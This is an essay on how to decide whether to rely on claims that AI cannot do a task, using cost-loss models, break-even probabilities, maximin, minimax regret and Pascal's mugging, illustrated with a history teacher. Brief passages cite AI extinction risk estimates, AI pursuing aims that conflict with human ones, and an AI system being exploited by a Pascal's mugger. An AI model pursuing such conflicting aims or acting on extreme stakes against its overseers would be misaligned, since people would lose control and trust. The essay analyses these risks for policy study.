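# Asymmetric costs of wrongly trusting a claimed AI limit

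## Relying on an AI limit as a decision

A claimed limit is a statement that AI systems cannot do some task, either ever or within the period that matters to the person deciding. Schools, companies and governments rely on such statements when they leave a danger unguarded because AI supposedly lacks the ability that would create it. A miss is being unprepared when AI turns out to be able to do the task, and a false alarm is preparing for an ability that AI then lacks for the whole period. The two mistakes rarely do equal harm, and much of the disagreement over how far to trust claimed limits is about what follows from that difference.

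In 2020, a hypothetical history teacher plans a two-year course and gives most of the marks to essays that pupils write at home, believing that no machine can write a passable one. If she is wrong, her marks stop measuring what pupils know, and pupils who do their own work are at a disadvantage to those who do not. She may find out halfway through the course, when changing the assessment is hardest. She could guard against this by moving some of the marks to a supervised exam, but she would lose teaching time and whatever a long essay trains that an exam does not.

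That limit no longer holds. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a book-length study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) disclose that language models did the primary drafting of the text, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. But this outcome does not settle whether the teacher decided badly, since luck also affects how decisions turn out. That depends on how likely the limit was to fall, given what she could have known, and how bad the consequences of each possible mistake would have been.

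### Three readings of "AI cannot"

The sentence "AI cannot write a history essay" can mean that no system can do it now, that no system will do it within the planning period, or that no system ever could. People slide between these meanings without noticing, though each needs a different kind of evidence. A test of today's systems can establish the claim about the present. The claim about the planning period is a forecast, so trends and track records are relevant. The claim that no system ever could requires an argument about what machines can do in principle.

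The teacher needs only a forecast of whether a machine will produce a passable essay about the French Revolution before her pupils leave school. Present failure is some evidence that it won't, but her course runs for two years, and a system that fails in September may succeed by the following June. A proof that machines could never write the essay would be enough, but she doesn't need one, nor does she need philosophers to settle whether a machine could understand its subject. Her critics would not show that she should prepare merely by refuting the claim that AI could never do the task, because a limit overcome in 2060 would not affect her course.

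The length of the planning period depends on the decision, particularly on how long it takes to change course. A teacher who can rewrite an assignment over a weekend does not need to look far ahead. Sarma and colleagues point out that unemployment insurance, retraining programmes and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that relies on AI not displacing workers therefore has to forecast over those years, even if it intends to act only once it sees displacement.

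One also has to say what counts as the limit falling. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the demonstration of a technical capability from its deployment and its effects on society, and argue that the three can come at different times. For the teacher, the relevant date is when her pupils can cheaply get an essay-writing tool, because a laboratory demonstration does not affect her marks. But Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help someone design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone sells access to it. The probability that a limit will fall is therefore the probability of a particular event by a particular date, and two people who give different numbers may have different events in mind.

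### The four outcomes and the break-even probability

With the event and the period fixed, the teacher either prepares or does not, and the limit either falls or holds. Preparation is any costly step she takes in advance to reduce the harm if the limit falls, and C is its cost. The loss if unprepared, L, is the harm she would suffer if the limit fell and she had not prepared. Preparation seldom prevents all of that harm, and its effectiveness, e, is the share of L that it prevents, from 0 to 1.

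| | The limit falls | The limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepared** | C + (1 − e) × L | C (false alarm) |
| **Unprepared** | L (miss) | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the limit falls within the period. If she does nothing, she loses L with probability p and nothing otherwise, so her expected loss is p × L. If she prepares, she pays C in either case, and with probability p she also suffers the part of the harm that preparation could not prevent. Her expected loss is then C + p × (1 − e) × L. Preparing is the better choice when the second sum is smaller than the first:

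C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L

Subtracting p × (1 − e) × L from both sides leaves C < p × e × L. In words, she should prepare when the harm that she can expect to prevent exceeds the cost of preventing it. Dividing by e × L gives the same rule as a threshold for p:

p > C / (e × L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, the chance of the limit falling above which preparation pays in expectation.

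Suppose preparing for an AI limit to fall means a certain loss of 2 units, but halves the loss if it does fall from 100 units to 50. Preparing breaks even when the chance of the limit falling is 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. A teacher who is 90% sure the limit will hold should prepare, because her expected loss is 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7 if she does and 10 if she doesn't. Her colleague, who is 99% sure, should leave his course as it is, because his expected loss is 2.5 if he prepares and 1 if he doesn't.

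Both teachers think the limit will probably hold, and they may well be right. That isn't enough reason for the first teacher not to prepare, because the break-even probability is 4%. It would be enough only if the break-even probability were 50% or more. For the colleague, a miss would also be fifty times as bad as preparing, yet preparing would be a waste. Unequal losses lower the probability at which preparing becomes worthwhile, but they don't show that the actual probability is that high.

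Effectiveness, e, is the term people most easily forget. If the supervised exam prevented only a tenth of the harm, the break-even probability would rise from 4% to 20%, and the teacher who is 90% sure should no longer prepare. If it prevented less than a fiftieth, preparing would not be worthwhile even for someone certain that the limit was about to fall. A very large L therefore does not justify a precaution that does not work. Some fields have estimates of e. According to *A cost effective solution to reduce disaster losses*, the international commission that protects the Rhine estimated in 2002 that emergency measures, such as moving machines and chemicals out of reach of the water, could prevent 50 to 75% of flood losses. Someone preparing for an AI system that does not yet exist has to guess how effective a precaution will be.

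### Where the rule comes from

Meteorologists developed this rule for people deciding whether to protect themselves against bad weather, and call it the cost-loss model. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, traces it to a 1950 paper by Thompson, with similar reasoning in Ångström and Bilham as early as 1922. Later papers most often associate the model with Allan Murphy, who did not originate it but did much to develop it in the 1970s. In its simplest form, protection works completely, so e is 1 and the threshold is C / L. In Palmer and Richardson's example in *Decisions, decisions…!*, the precaution costs a tenth of the loss, so one should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) allows for partial protection by splitting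 the loss into preventable and unpreventable parts. It divides C by the preventable part, which equals e × L. Forecasters still use the model. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), a paper on predicting extreme rainfall up to six hours ahead, applies it to test whether forecasts can reduce the expense of protective decisions.

Weather decisions also give some idea of what real thresholds look like. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, collects the few studies that have estimated C / L: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learning weather forecasting, treats ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. A break-even probability of 4% is therefore ordinary. A fruit grower can be right to protect his trees on nights when frost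 is unlikely, even though most of those nights will be false alarms. These figures don't tell us the ratio for any AI limit, but they suggest that "you prepared and nothing happened" is weak evidence of a bad decision.

Underestimating a threat costs money, as false alarms do. Molina and Rudik (2023), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied major hurricanes in the United States since 2005. Forecasts of higher wind speeds led people to spend more on protection before landfall, and forecasts that were too low increased damage and rebuilding costs. They estimate that better forecasts since 2007 have cut the cost of hurricanes by 18%. A more accurate p is therefore worth paying for, apart from the value of any particular precaution.

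Wilks's work on weather forecasts also bears directly on flat statements that AI cannot do something. It compares a forecaster who gives probabilities with one who says only "adverse weather" or "no adverse weather". The second forecaster must choose a probability at which to switch from one phrase to the other, and his choice will suit only users whose ratio of precaution cost to loss (C / L) matches it. In Wilks's invented set of forecasts, bad weather comes on 30% of occasions. If the forecaster warns only when he thinks it at least as likely as not, bad weather arrives unannounced on 8.8% of occasions, more than a quarter of all the bad weather. On those figures, anyone whose precaution costs less than about an eighth of the loss would do better to ignore the forecaster and protect every time. Wilks objects that such a forecaster in effect makes the decision for his users without knowing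 their circumstances.

An expert who says that AI will not be able to do some task in the next five years may mean that the chance is below one half or that it is below one in a thousand, and the history teacher cannot tell which from his statement. Her threshold is 4%, so she would have reason to prepare if the chance were anywhere near one half, and reason to stop worrying if it were below one in a thousand.

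The analogy with weather forecasting is limited because nobody has a comparable record for AI. Weather forecasters see the outcome within days and can correct themselves against a long record. A single half-year of American rain forecasts in 1980 gave about 12,000 cases for one of the probabilities that Wilks discusses, enough for users to take a stated probability at face value. Sarma and colleagues note that no forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) have been resolved, since it has not arrived. They also cite a review of 95 predictions in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasts about limits on narrower tasks do get resolved, but much less often than rain forecasts.

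A rough estimate of p can be enough, because the decision depends only on whether p is above or below the break-even probability. If the break-even probability is 4%, someone who can only place p between 10% and 40% already knows what to do. A better forecast would be worth having for someone whose range is 1% to 10%, since that range includes 4%.

Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, describes the expected-loss rule as the one that minimises expense in the long run, and adds that an operator with little capital, whom a short run of losses could ruin, would sensibly protect more often. Laugesen (2023) lists the assumption that users are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average expense, among the critical limitations of the standard way of valuing forecasts. The fall of an AI limit is closer to a one-off event than to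 a recurring one like frost. Some people therefore prefer to leave out probabilities and rank options by their worst outcome (maximin) or their largest possible regret (minimax regret). The expected-loss rule seems the right place to start for losses that the decider can absorb, but it is less clear whether it should also govern losses that nobody could absorb.

### Who pays and who is harmed

In the orchard, the same grower pays for protection and loses the fruit without it. In most decisions about AI, C and L don't fall so neatly on one person. The teacher bears C because she writes and marks the new exam herself, but most of L falls on honest pupils and on the universities that trust her marks.

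Suppose she bears all of C but only a tenth of L, and considers only her own interest. Her loss is then 10 rather than 100, and her private break-even probability is 2 / (0.5 × 10), or 40%. If the chance that the limit falls is 10%, she will do nothing, although preparing would leave everyone taken together better off by 3 units. Her pupils' parents bear some of L and none of C, so their break-even probability is zero and they will want the exam however small the chance. All of them may still agree exactly on what AI will be able to do. Sarma and colleagues observe the same of a government official and a venture capitalist, who can accept identical forecasts and still weigh security against innovation differently.

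When the preparation is a law, its burdens also fall unevenly. Sarma and colleagues warn that the cost of complying with premature or badly designed regulation favours large, established firms over start-ups, and that barriers to open-source development concentrate power in a few laboratories. A false alarm could therefore give a big company an advantage over its rivals. They also note that the harm from a failure to prepare is vivid and easy to blame on someone, whereas the harm from too much precaution is diffuse and delayed, and includes research that never began. An official who expects blame for a miss but not for a false alarm has a reason to over-prepare, while a developer who pays for safeguards has a reason to under-prepare if strangers bear the harm of leaving them out. These two pressures do not necessarily cancel out.

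The rule adds everyone's costs and losses together. That requires a common unit, and Zhu and colleagues concede that some losses, such as loss of life, are hard to express in dollars. The rule also doesn't settle whether the people who bear the costs have a fair complaint. A precaution can be worth its total cost and still be an imposition on the few who bear it. In that case, the remedy may be to compensate them rather than drop the precaution.

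### From a contingency plan to a ban

The teacher can prepare in several ways, each with its own C and e. She could write an exam paper and keep it in reserve, move half the marks to a supervised exam now, as in the worked example, or give up home essays altogether. The figures in the following table are invented for illustration, with L still at 100.

| Option | C | e | Break-even against doing nothing | Break-even against the option above it |
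|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare exam paper in a drawer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1% | – |
| Half the marks moved to an exam | 2 | 0.5 | 4% | 6% |
| No home essays at all | 20 | 0.9 | 22% | 45% |

The last column should decide the matter. If the chance of the limit falling is 30%, the expected loss is 30 from doing nothing, 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 23 from banning home essays, and 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 17 from moving half the marks to an exam. The ban is better than doing nothing but worse than the exam. A drastic measure nearly always looks better compared with doing nothing than with the next most drastic measure. Here the ban imposes 18 more units of loss than the exam whether or not the limit falls, and prevents 40 more units of harm if it does, so it is worth choosing over the exam only if the chance exceeds 18 / 40, or 45%.

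This partly addresses Sarma and colleagues' worry that arguments from lopsided costs can justify almost any amount of precautionary spending, since one can defend each further step by pointing to a possible catastrophe. If each further step must prevent enough additional harm to justify its cost, the spending stops somewhere. Where it stops still depends on L, and with a large enough L it may not stop soon. The table also leaves out the option of postponing the choice. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss model to a user who postpones it.

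People who argue about preparing for AI often have different rows of such a table in mind. In the case for preparing early, as Sarma and colleagues set it out, a false alarm leads to some investment in technical staff and in the capacity to evaluate and monitor AI systems, much of which would be useful anyway. In the case against, it leads to regulation that shuts out small firms and holds back defensive uses of AI. Both sides call this the cost of over-preparing, but C is close to zero in the first case and may be very large in the second. The two sides could therefore agree on p, L and the rule and still reach opposite conclusions.

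## The case for preparing even if the limit will probably hold

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks people should start preparing for machines more intelligent than themselves without waiting for proof that such machines can be built. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) argues that the idea that makes something possible can come within hours of an expert calling it impossible. His example is from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine". The next day, on a London street, the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes a nucleus and frees more neutrons, which go on to strike other nuclei. In a set of lecture slides,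 Russell (2017) answered "It'll never happen" with only these two dates.

Two years later, Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity." He was answering a report from the AI100 project, which stated that superhuman robots were probably not even possible and, he complains, gave no argument for it. Someone who bets on a limit may well be right, but the bet gives no protection if the limit fails, which is when insurance is needed. In the break-even rule, confidence in a limit lowers p but leaves L unchanged. In the 2014 piece, he asked only for a convincing argument that the danger was more than infinitesimally likely.

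Russell also denies that preparation for a distant danger can wait. He argues that the right time to start depends on how long preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to begin work. But the astronomers would know that the asteroid was coming, whereas Russell's opponents dispute that superhuman AI will arrive. The comparison is therefore a good reason to count lead time when setting the planning period, but not a reason to raise p.

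His other addition concerns L, because an accident can stall a technology's development as well as harm the people nearby. Russell points out that after Chernobyl, the world added nuclear capacity between 1991 and 2010 at an average of about a tenth of the earlier rate. If an AI disaster had a similar effect, the loss from being unprepared would include the medicines and safer cars that opponents of precaution want to protect.

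### What the Rutherford story cannot show

Rutherford's claim was narrower than people usually remember. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) explains that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons from a new accelerator, and that his judgement was reasonable for that method. The report in *The Times* kept this qualification, but other coverage dropped it. Four days later, *Nature* warned its readers off atomic power in general, and the quotation collection Today in Science History gives the *New York Herald Tribune*'s headline as "Atom Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told". The same can happen when a researcher means that current language models cannot do something, but a newspaper reports that AI cannot do it.

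Rutherford may not have believed the broad claim. Backreaction reports historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared the release of that energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. If Jenkin is right, the episode is a poor example of an expert's honest mistake, but it gives the public another reason not to rely on an expert's dismissal for its safety, since the expert may have motives other than accuracy.

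The case for calling atomic power impossible changed overnight, but the limit itself took years to overcome. In 1933 Szilard had an idea but no material in which it would work. He demonstrated neutrons splitting uranium in March 1939, the first reactor ran in 1942, and the bomb came in 1945. A government that had taken Szilard seriously at once would have had twelve years to prepare.

People retell Rutherford's remark because it failed so quickly, and they do not retell the dismissals that held. This one case therefore cannot establish how often expert dismissals fail, so it cannot be used to set p. It does show that an eminent scientist's "never" does not justify a probability of zero. Russell's argument requires little more than that when preparation takes few resources, but it requires much more when preparation takes many.

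### No agreed alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, argues that the approach of advanced AI won't be obvious in time, which is a reason not to wait for clear signs before preparing. He starts from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time, and students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded 10% of the time.

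Yudkowsky argues that people in a group stay put more because they fear looking foolish than because they doubt there is a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody loses face by walking out. He expects many signs that artificial general intelligence is coming but none that works like a fire alarm, because people will always be able to argue about what each sign means. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude either that AI had advanced or that chess was easier than it had looked, and Yudkowsky himself mostly concluded the second.

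Yudkowsky gives several reasons why even experts cannot tell how close an advance is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he supervised one. Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether the advance is fifty years away or two. He adds that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them. Researchers also judge a task's difficulty by today's tools, although he thinks one graduate student can do in a week whatever the whole field could barely manage with neural networks five years earlier.

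Yudkowsky's best evidence about AI itself is an exchange at a conference. A panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered hesitantly. One chose a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other chose Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and predicted that the best systems, which then scored 50 to 60%, would not reach 80 to 90%. Within months a new result reached about 70%, which, as Yudkowsky grants, did not refute the prediction. He cares more about the silence, which suggested to him that the panel's confidence about the coming decades did not come from a model of progress they could also use to rule things out over two years.

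Yudkowsky picked the anecdotes because the forecasts failed, so they have the same fault as Rutherford's remark. He partly concedes this when he notes that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty. But Fermi was as sure of his limit as the teacher was of hers, and she should still prepare. So even if his figure was perfectly calibrated, preparation would have been worthwhile if the costs were the same as hers.

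MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the choice Yudkowsky leaves his readers: "You can either act despite that, or not act." That is too quick, because his argument also gives a reason to limit precautions. If the signs look the same two years and fifty years before a limit falls, someone who acts without waiting for clearer signs may be acting for fifty years. A teacher whose supervised exams add 2 units of burden to each two-year course would by then have added 50, which equals all the harm the exam would prevent in the one course when the limit fell. The argument therefore supports precautions that are light enough to keep up for a long time. It also applies more to groups than to individuals. The teacher can act alone on unclear signs, while a government that needs the agreement of voters and other governments is more like the students in the smoke-filled room. Those who favour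 preparing in stages have to consider whether governments could agree beforehand on what would count as an alarm.

### Choosing by the worst outcome or by regret

If nobody can interpret the signs, nobody can estimate p reliably enough to use the expected-loss rule. The remaining rules are maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcome, and minimax regret, which ranks them by their largest possible regret. Regret is how much more one lost than one would have lost by making the best choice in hindsight.

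In the first worked example, the teacher's preparation had a cost of 2 and an effectiveness of one half, and the possible loss was 100. If the limit falls, preparing was the best choice in hindsight, so her regret is 0 if she prepared and 100 − 52 = 48 if she didn't. If the limit holds, doing nothing was the best choice, so her regret if she prepared is the 2 units she spent.

| | Loss if the limit falls | Loss if it holds | Worst loss | Largest regret |
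|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepared** | 52 | 2 | 52 | 2 |
| **Unprepared** | 100 | 0 | 100 | 48 |

Under both maximin and minimax regret, she should prepare, because these rules use only the losses in the table, which don't depend on how likely the limit is to fall. She should therefore still choose the exam under either rule even if she has good reason to put that chance at 0.1%. Her expected loss is then 2 + 0.001 × 50 = 2.05 if she prepares and 0.1 if she does not, so under the expected-loss rule she should leave the course unchanged.

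With two options and two outcomes, maximin and minimax regret each give the same answer as the expected-loss rule with a fixed value of p, the probability that the limit falls. Under maximin, she should prepare whenever C + (1 − e) × L is less than L, which means whenever C is less than e × L. This is the expected-loss rule with p set to 1, so she acts as if the limit were certain to fall. Under minimax regret, she should prepare whenever C is less than e × L − C, which means whenever the break-even probability is below one half. This is the expected-loss rule with p set to 0.5, so she acts as if the limit were as likely to fall as to hold.

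Maximin and minimax regret differ more when drastic options are available. In the earlier table of options, a ban on home essays cost 20 and prevented 90% of the harm, which left a worst outcome of 30. Maximin favours the ban over the exam and would do so until the ban's cost passed 42. Minimax regret also favours the ban, but narrowly, with a largest regret of 20 against 22 for the exam, and it would switch to the exam if the ban cost more than 21. The worry that precautionary reasoning can justify almost any cost therefore applies mainly to maximin. Minimax regret is more restrained because it counts the cost of a false alarm as regret, though in this example it still accepts a high cost. On the expected-loss rule, the ban was worth choosing over the exam only if the chance of the limit falling exceeded 45%.

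### Tokson's use of maximin

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) argues that when a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and its costs and benefits are uncertain, officials should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome, a rule called maximin. The paper responds to *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter by computer scientists, which had argued that governments should not restrict AI based on risks that nobody can quantify. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, answers that governments regularly act on risks they can only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. He thinks maximin favors regulating AI now, and he calls SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models, a small step in the right direction.

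Tokson treats the risk as at least partly known. He reports that a majority of AI experts in a recent survey put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He also thinks we can estimate the parts of the problem separately and multiply them: how likely researchers are to build AI more capable than people, how likely that AI is to pursue aims that conflict with human ones, and how a less capable species tends to fare beside a more capable one. Critics dispute whether such figures mean anything. If they do, Tokson hardly needs maximin, because with a chance of extinction anywhere near 10%, the expected-loss rule already favours any precaution that is reasonably effective and not enormously expensive.

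Tokson also allows that regulation might be unjustified on other grounds, for example if officials judged that the benefits it would impede outweighed the harms. This exception is sensible, but it is inconsistent with strict maximin, under which officials would compare only the worst outcomes. In practice, he defends something closer to a presumption that a lack of exact numbers should not excuse officials from acting on a serious threat. This claim is weaker than maximin and much easier to accept.

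### Sunstein's conditions

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that a general duty of precaution would forbid every possible step, including doing nothing, because there are risks on all sides. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the maximin rule, which selects the option with the least bad worst case, "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but lists four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst case is so bad, or likely enough, that an ordinary expected-value calculation might justify eliminating it anyway. The third is a distribution with a fat tail, where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Only the fourth requires a separate justification for maximin. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, in which people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

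Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses that fourth situation and includes AI among the examples. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who gave three features that make maximin reasonable: the chooser cannot assign probabilities or is extremely unsure of them, cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a precautionary principle on these features and added that the threat must be realistic. For a claimed AI limit, the conditions are deep uncertainty about whether it will hold, a credible catastrophe if it fails, and a precaution that gives up little.

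The history teacher does not meet the conditions for using maximin, because a term of worthless marks is not a catastrophe and she has some idea of the odds. An official thinking about AI systems that help design pathogens comes much closer, but whether he meets them depends on which precaution he is considering. Hiring people who can evaluate such systems gives up little, while halting the research could mean losing new medicines. Sunstein regards lost benefits of that size as a serious problem for maximin, along with high costs and precautions that create uncertain risks of their own.

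Officials who know only a range may need no special rule, just as a rough estimate of p can be enough. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth its cost even at the bottom of the range. The same reasoning can count against precaution. If banning a technology would prevent $500 million in harm but give up at least $600 million in benefits, officials should not ban it.

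He is just as critical of the usual response to ignorance, which is to treat every outcome as equally likely. He calls that assumption essentially arbitrary, since by hypothesis there is no reason to believe it. The same objection applies to minimax regret, at least in the teacher's two-by-two case, where the rule gives the same answers as assuming an even chance. A defender can fairly reply, if they truly have no estimate of p, that the rule was never meant to provide one, only to limit how wrong one can turn out to be.

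### Surprises that nobody has listed

Both rules assume that people can at least list what might happen. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin defend precaution for people who can't, because the surprises they fail to foresee will be mostly unpleasant. This argument has some merit, since people plan for the circumstances they expect, and a change is more likely to upset a plan than to improve it. The teacher has designed her course for a world without essay-writing machines, and most changes to that world would make her marks worse.

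Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe how badly standard theory handles such surprises. It has the decider list the possible states of the world and treat everything else as impossible. They mention two economists who modelled how the American central bank weighed three rival theories of inflation from 1960 onwards. Two of the theories did not exist yet, so the economists gave each a starting probability of 1%, although nobody in 1959 could have had any opinion of them. Dominitz and Manski would instead add a catch-all state to the list and have the decider set bounds on how good or bad things could be in it. A decider who shares Grant and Quiggin's view will put the lower bound well below anything else on the list.

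The view also has some historical support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives as one motive for precaution the many early warnings that people disregarded and then regretted. But warnings that came to nothing leave less of a record. Sunstein answers that some surprises are "miracles", extraordinarily large benefits with a low or unknown probability, and that they may mirror the worst cases. An AI system that unexpectedly turned out to be able to design drugs would both disprove a claimed limit and be a miracle in this sense. The claim that surprises are mostly unpleasant seems right for someone defending an arrangement that already works, like the teacher, but much less certain for a whole society deciding whether to allow a technology.

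### When there is good evidence for the limit

Critics of maximin and minimax regret most often object that anyone who ignores probability must also ignore good evidence. Under either rule, the teacher should prepare whether the chance of the limit falling is 30% or years of careful testing have reduced it to 0.1%. No study of what AI can do could change her decision unless it ruled out the possibility altogether. In an example from Gardiner, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Maximin favors B. Sunstein remarks that if A were 99.99999% likely to bring the $100, and B were as likely to bring the slap, A might seem better.

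Rawls and Gardiner can answer that they never recommended the rule for such a case. Someone who knows the odds to seven digits is not deeply uncertain, so the first condition fails. This answer works, but it makes the rule depend on which threats count as realistic, and that seems hard to decide without some rough idea of probability. A limit with strong evidence behind it should drop out at this stage, before anyone considers worst cases. Precaution then applies only to limits with weak support, such as the one the AI100 report asserts without support.

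A less abrupt remedy is to let unlikely outcomes count for less. Dominitz and Manski give each state of the world a weight between 0 and 1 for how seriously the decider takes it, and multiply the regret in that state by its weight. Unlike probabilities, the weights need not add up to 1. They prove that if minimax regret chooses an option that is also the best one in a certain state, taking that state more seriously never counts against that option. Weighted maximin often lacks such properties. When all outcomes are positive amounts of welfare, for instance, a state with a weight of zero becomes the worst state, so an outcome that the decider considers impossible can affect the choice.

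In the teacher's case, suppose the limit holding has a weight of 1 and the limit falling has a weight of w. Her largest weighted regret is 2 if she prepares and 48 × w if she does not, so she should prepare when w is more than 2/48, or about 4.2%. If w is 0.1%, she can leave the course alone. The weights let evidence affect the decision again, but they also make the rule little different from deciding by probabilities. A weight of 1/24 against 1 is the same ratio as a probability of 4% against 96%, and 4% was her original break-even probability.

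So the objection works against anyone who would prepare for every limit to fall, regardless of the evidence. It does not refute the more careful position that a small chance of a limit falling can justify an easy precaution, and that a confident assertion is no evidence that the chance is small. The teacher who puts p at 0.1% needs support for that figure, just as her colleague would need support for 30%.

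People who are sure of a limit sometimes favour controls as well. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier dismissed the fear of AI taking over the world as a kind of religion and said that no algorithm was yet good enough to direct a swarm of small killer drones. He also insisted that society had to do something to stop such drones from proliferating. His reason was that the drones would be as deadly with teenagers or terrorists directing them as with an AI. Controls would therefore be worth having whether or not the limit fell, and the case for them does not depend on maximin.

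## The objection that this is Pascal's mugging

People cite claimed AI limits to set aside dangers ranging from cheating on essays to human extinction. Critics often dismiss arguments about extinction as Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a promised or threatened outcome is so large that it determines the choice despite its tiny probability.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a stranger who claims to have magic powers from outside our world and demands five dollars. If he doesn't get the money, he says, he will run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. In Donald Knuth's notation for huge numbers, 3^^3 is already about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the probability that he is telling the truth were a decimal point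 followed by enough zeros to fill a Bible and then a 1, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give more or less 3^^^^3 expected deaths, so anyone who decides by expected losses should apparently pay.

Yudkowsky was worried about a machine that decided this way. One formal version of Occam's razor gives a hypothesis a lower probability when it takes a longer computer program to describe, counting the shortest program that works. A short program can describe a gigantic number, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. A person would laugh at the stranger, but an AI system that followed the calculation would take the demand seriously. Yudkowsky offered no solution and wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars.

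*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the story into a dialogue with Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal in which Pascal gives him the wallet now and gets back a multiple of its contents tomorrow. When Pascal declines, the mugger claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can grant any finite number of happy days. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the man will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion. His 10 livres are worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would be a fair bet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives Pascal an expected 100 days in exchange for one. Because Pascal is committed to maximising expected value, he hands over the wallet.

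Blaise Pascal argued that one should wager on God because belief requires a finite sacrifice and heaven would be infinitely good. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including, in Yudkowsky's example, one who admits only atheists to heaven. If each offers an infinite reward, one can argue that the rewards cancel. The stakes in Pascal's mugging are finite, and Bostrom's mugger insists that his powers are too. Finite expected values cancel only if they are exactly equal, and when the stakes are large enough, the slightest difference between two tiny probabilities makes a large difference in expected value.

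### What a trillion does to the break-even rule

The break-even rule does not guard against Pascal's mugging. Suppose someone persuades the history teacher that an essay-writing machine would bring down civilisation, and she raises L from 100 to a trillion. With C still at 2 and e at 0.5, her break-even probability drops from 4% to 4 in a trillion. Her colleague's 99% confidence in the limit is then no longer enough to excuse him, and even 99.9999% would be too low.

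The checks that kept the rule sensible also fail. When L was 100, an exam that prevented less than a fiftieth of the harm was never worth holding. With L at a trillion, an exam that prevents a billionth of the harm is worth holding as soon as the chance of the limit falling exceeds 0.2%. Comparing each measure with the next most drastic one doesn't help either, because the chance needed for the ban on home essays to beat the exam drops from 45% to 45 in a trillion.

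One natural defence is to lower p as L rises. Bostrom's Pascal does this early on when he gives the mugger a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning with 100 livres and a much lower chance of returning with 20,000. Baumann (2009) points out in *Counting on numbers* that the mugger doesn't object. The defence is sound but limited. "A machine will write passable essays and civilisation will therefore collapse" requires more to be true than "a machine will write passable essays", so the teacher should not use her estimate for the essays as her estimate for the collapse.

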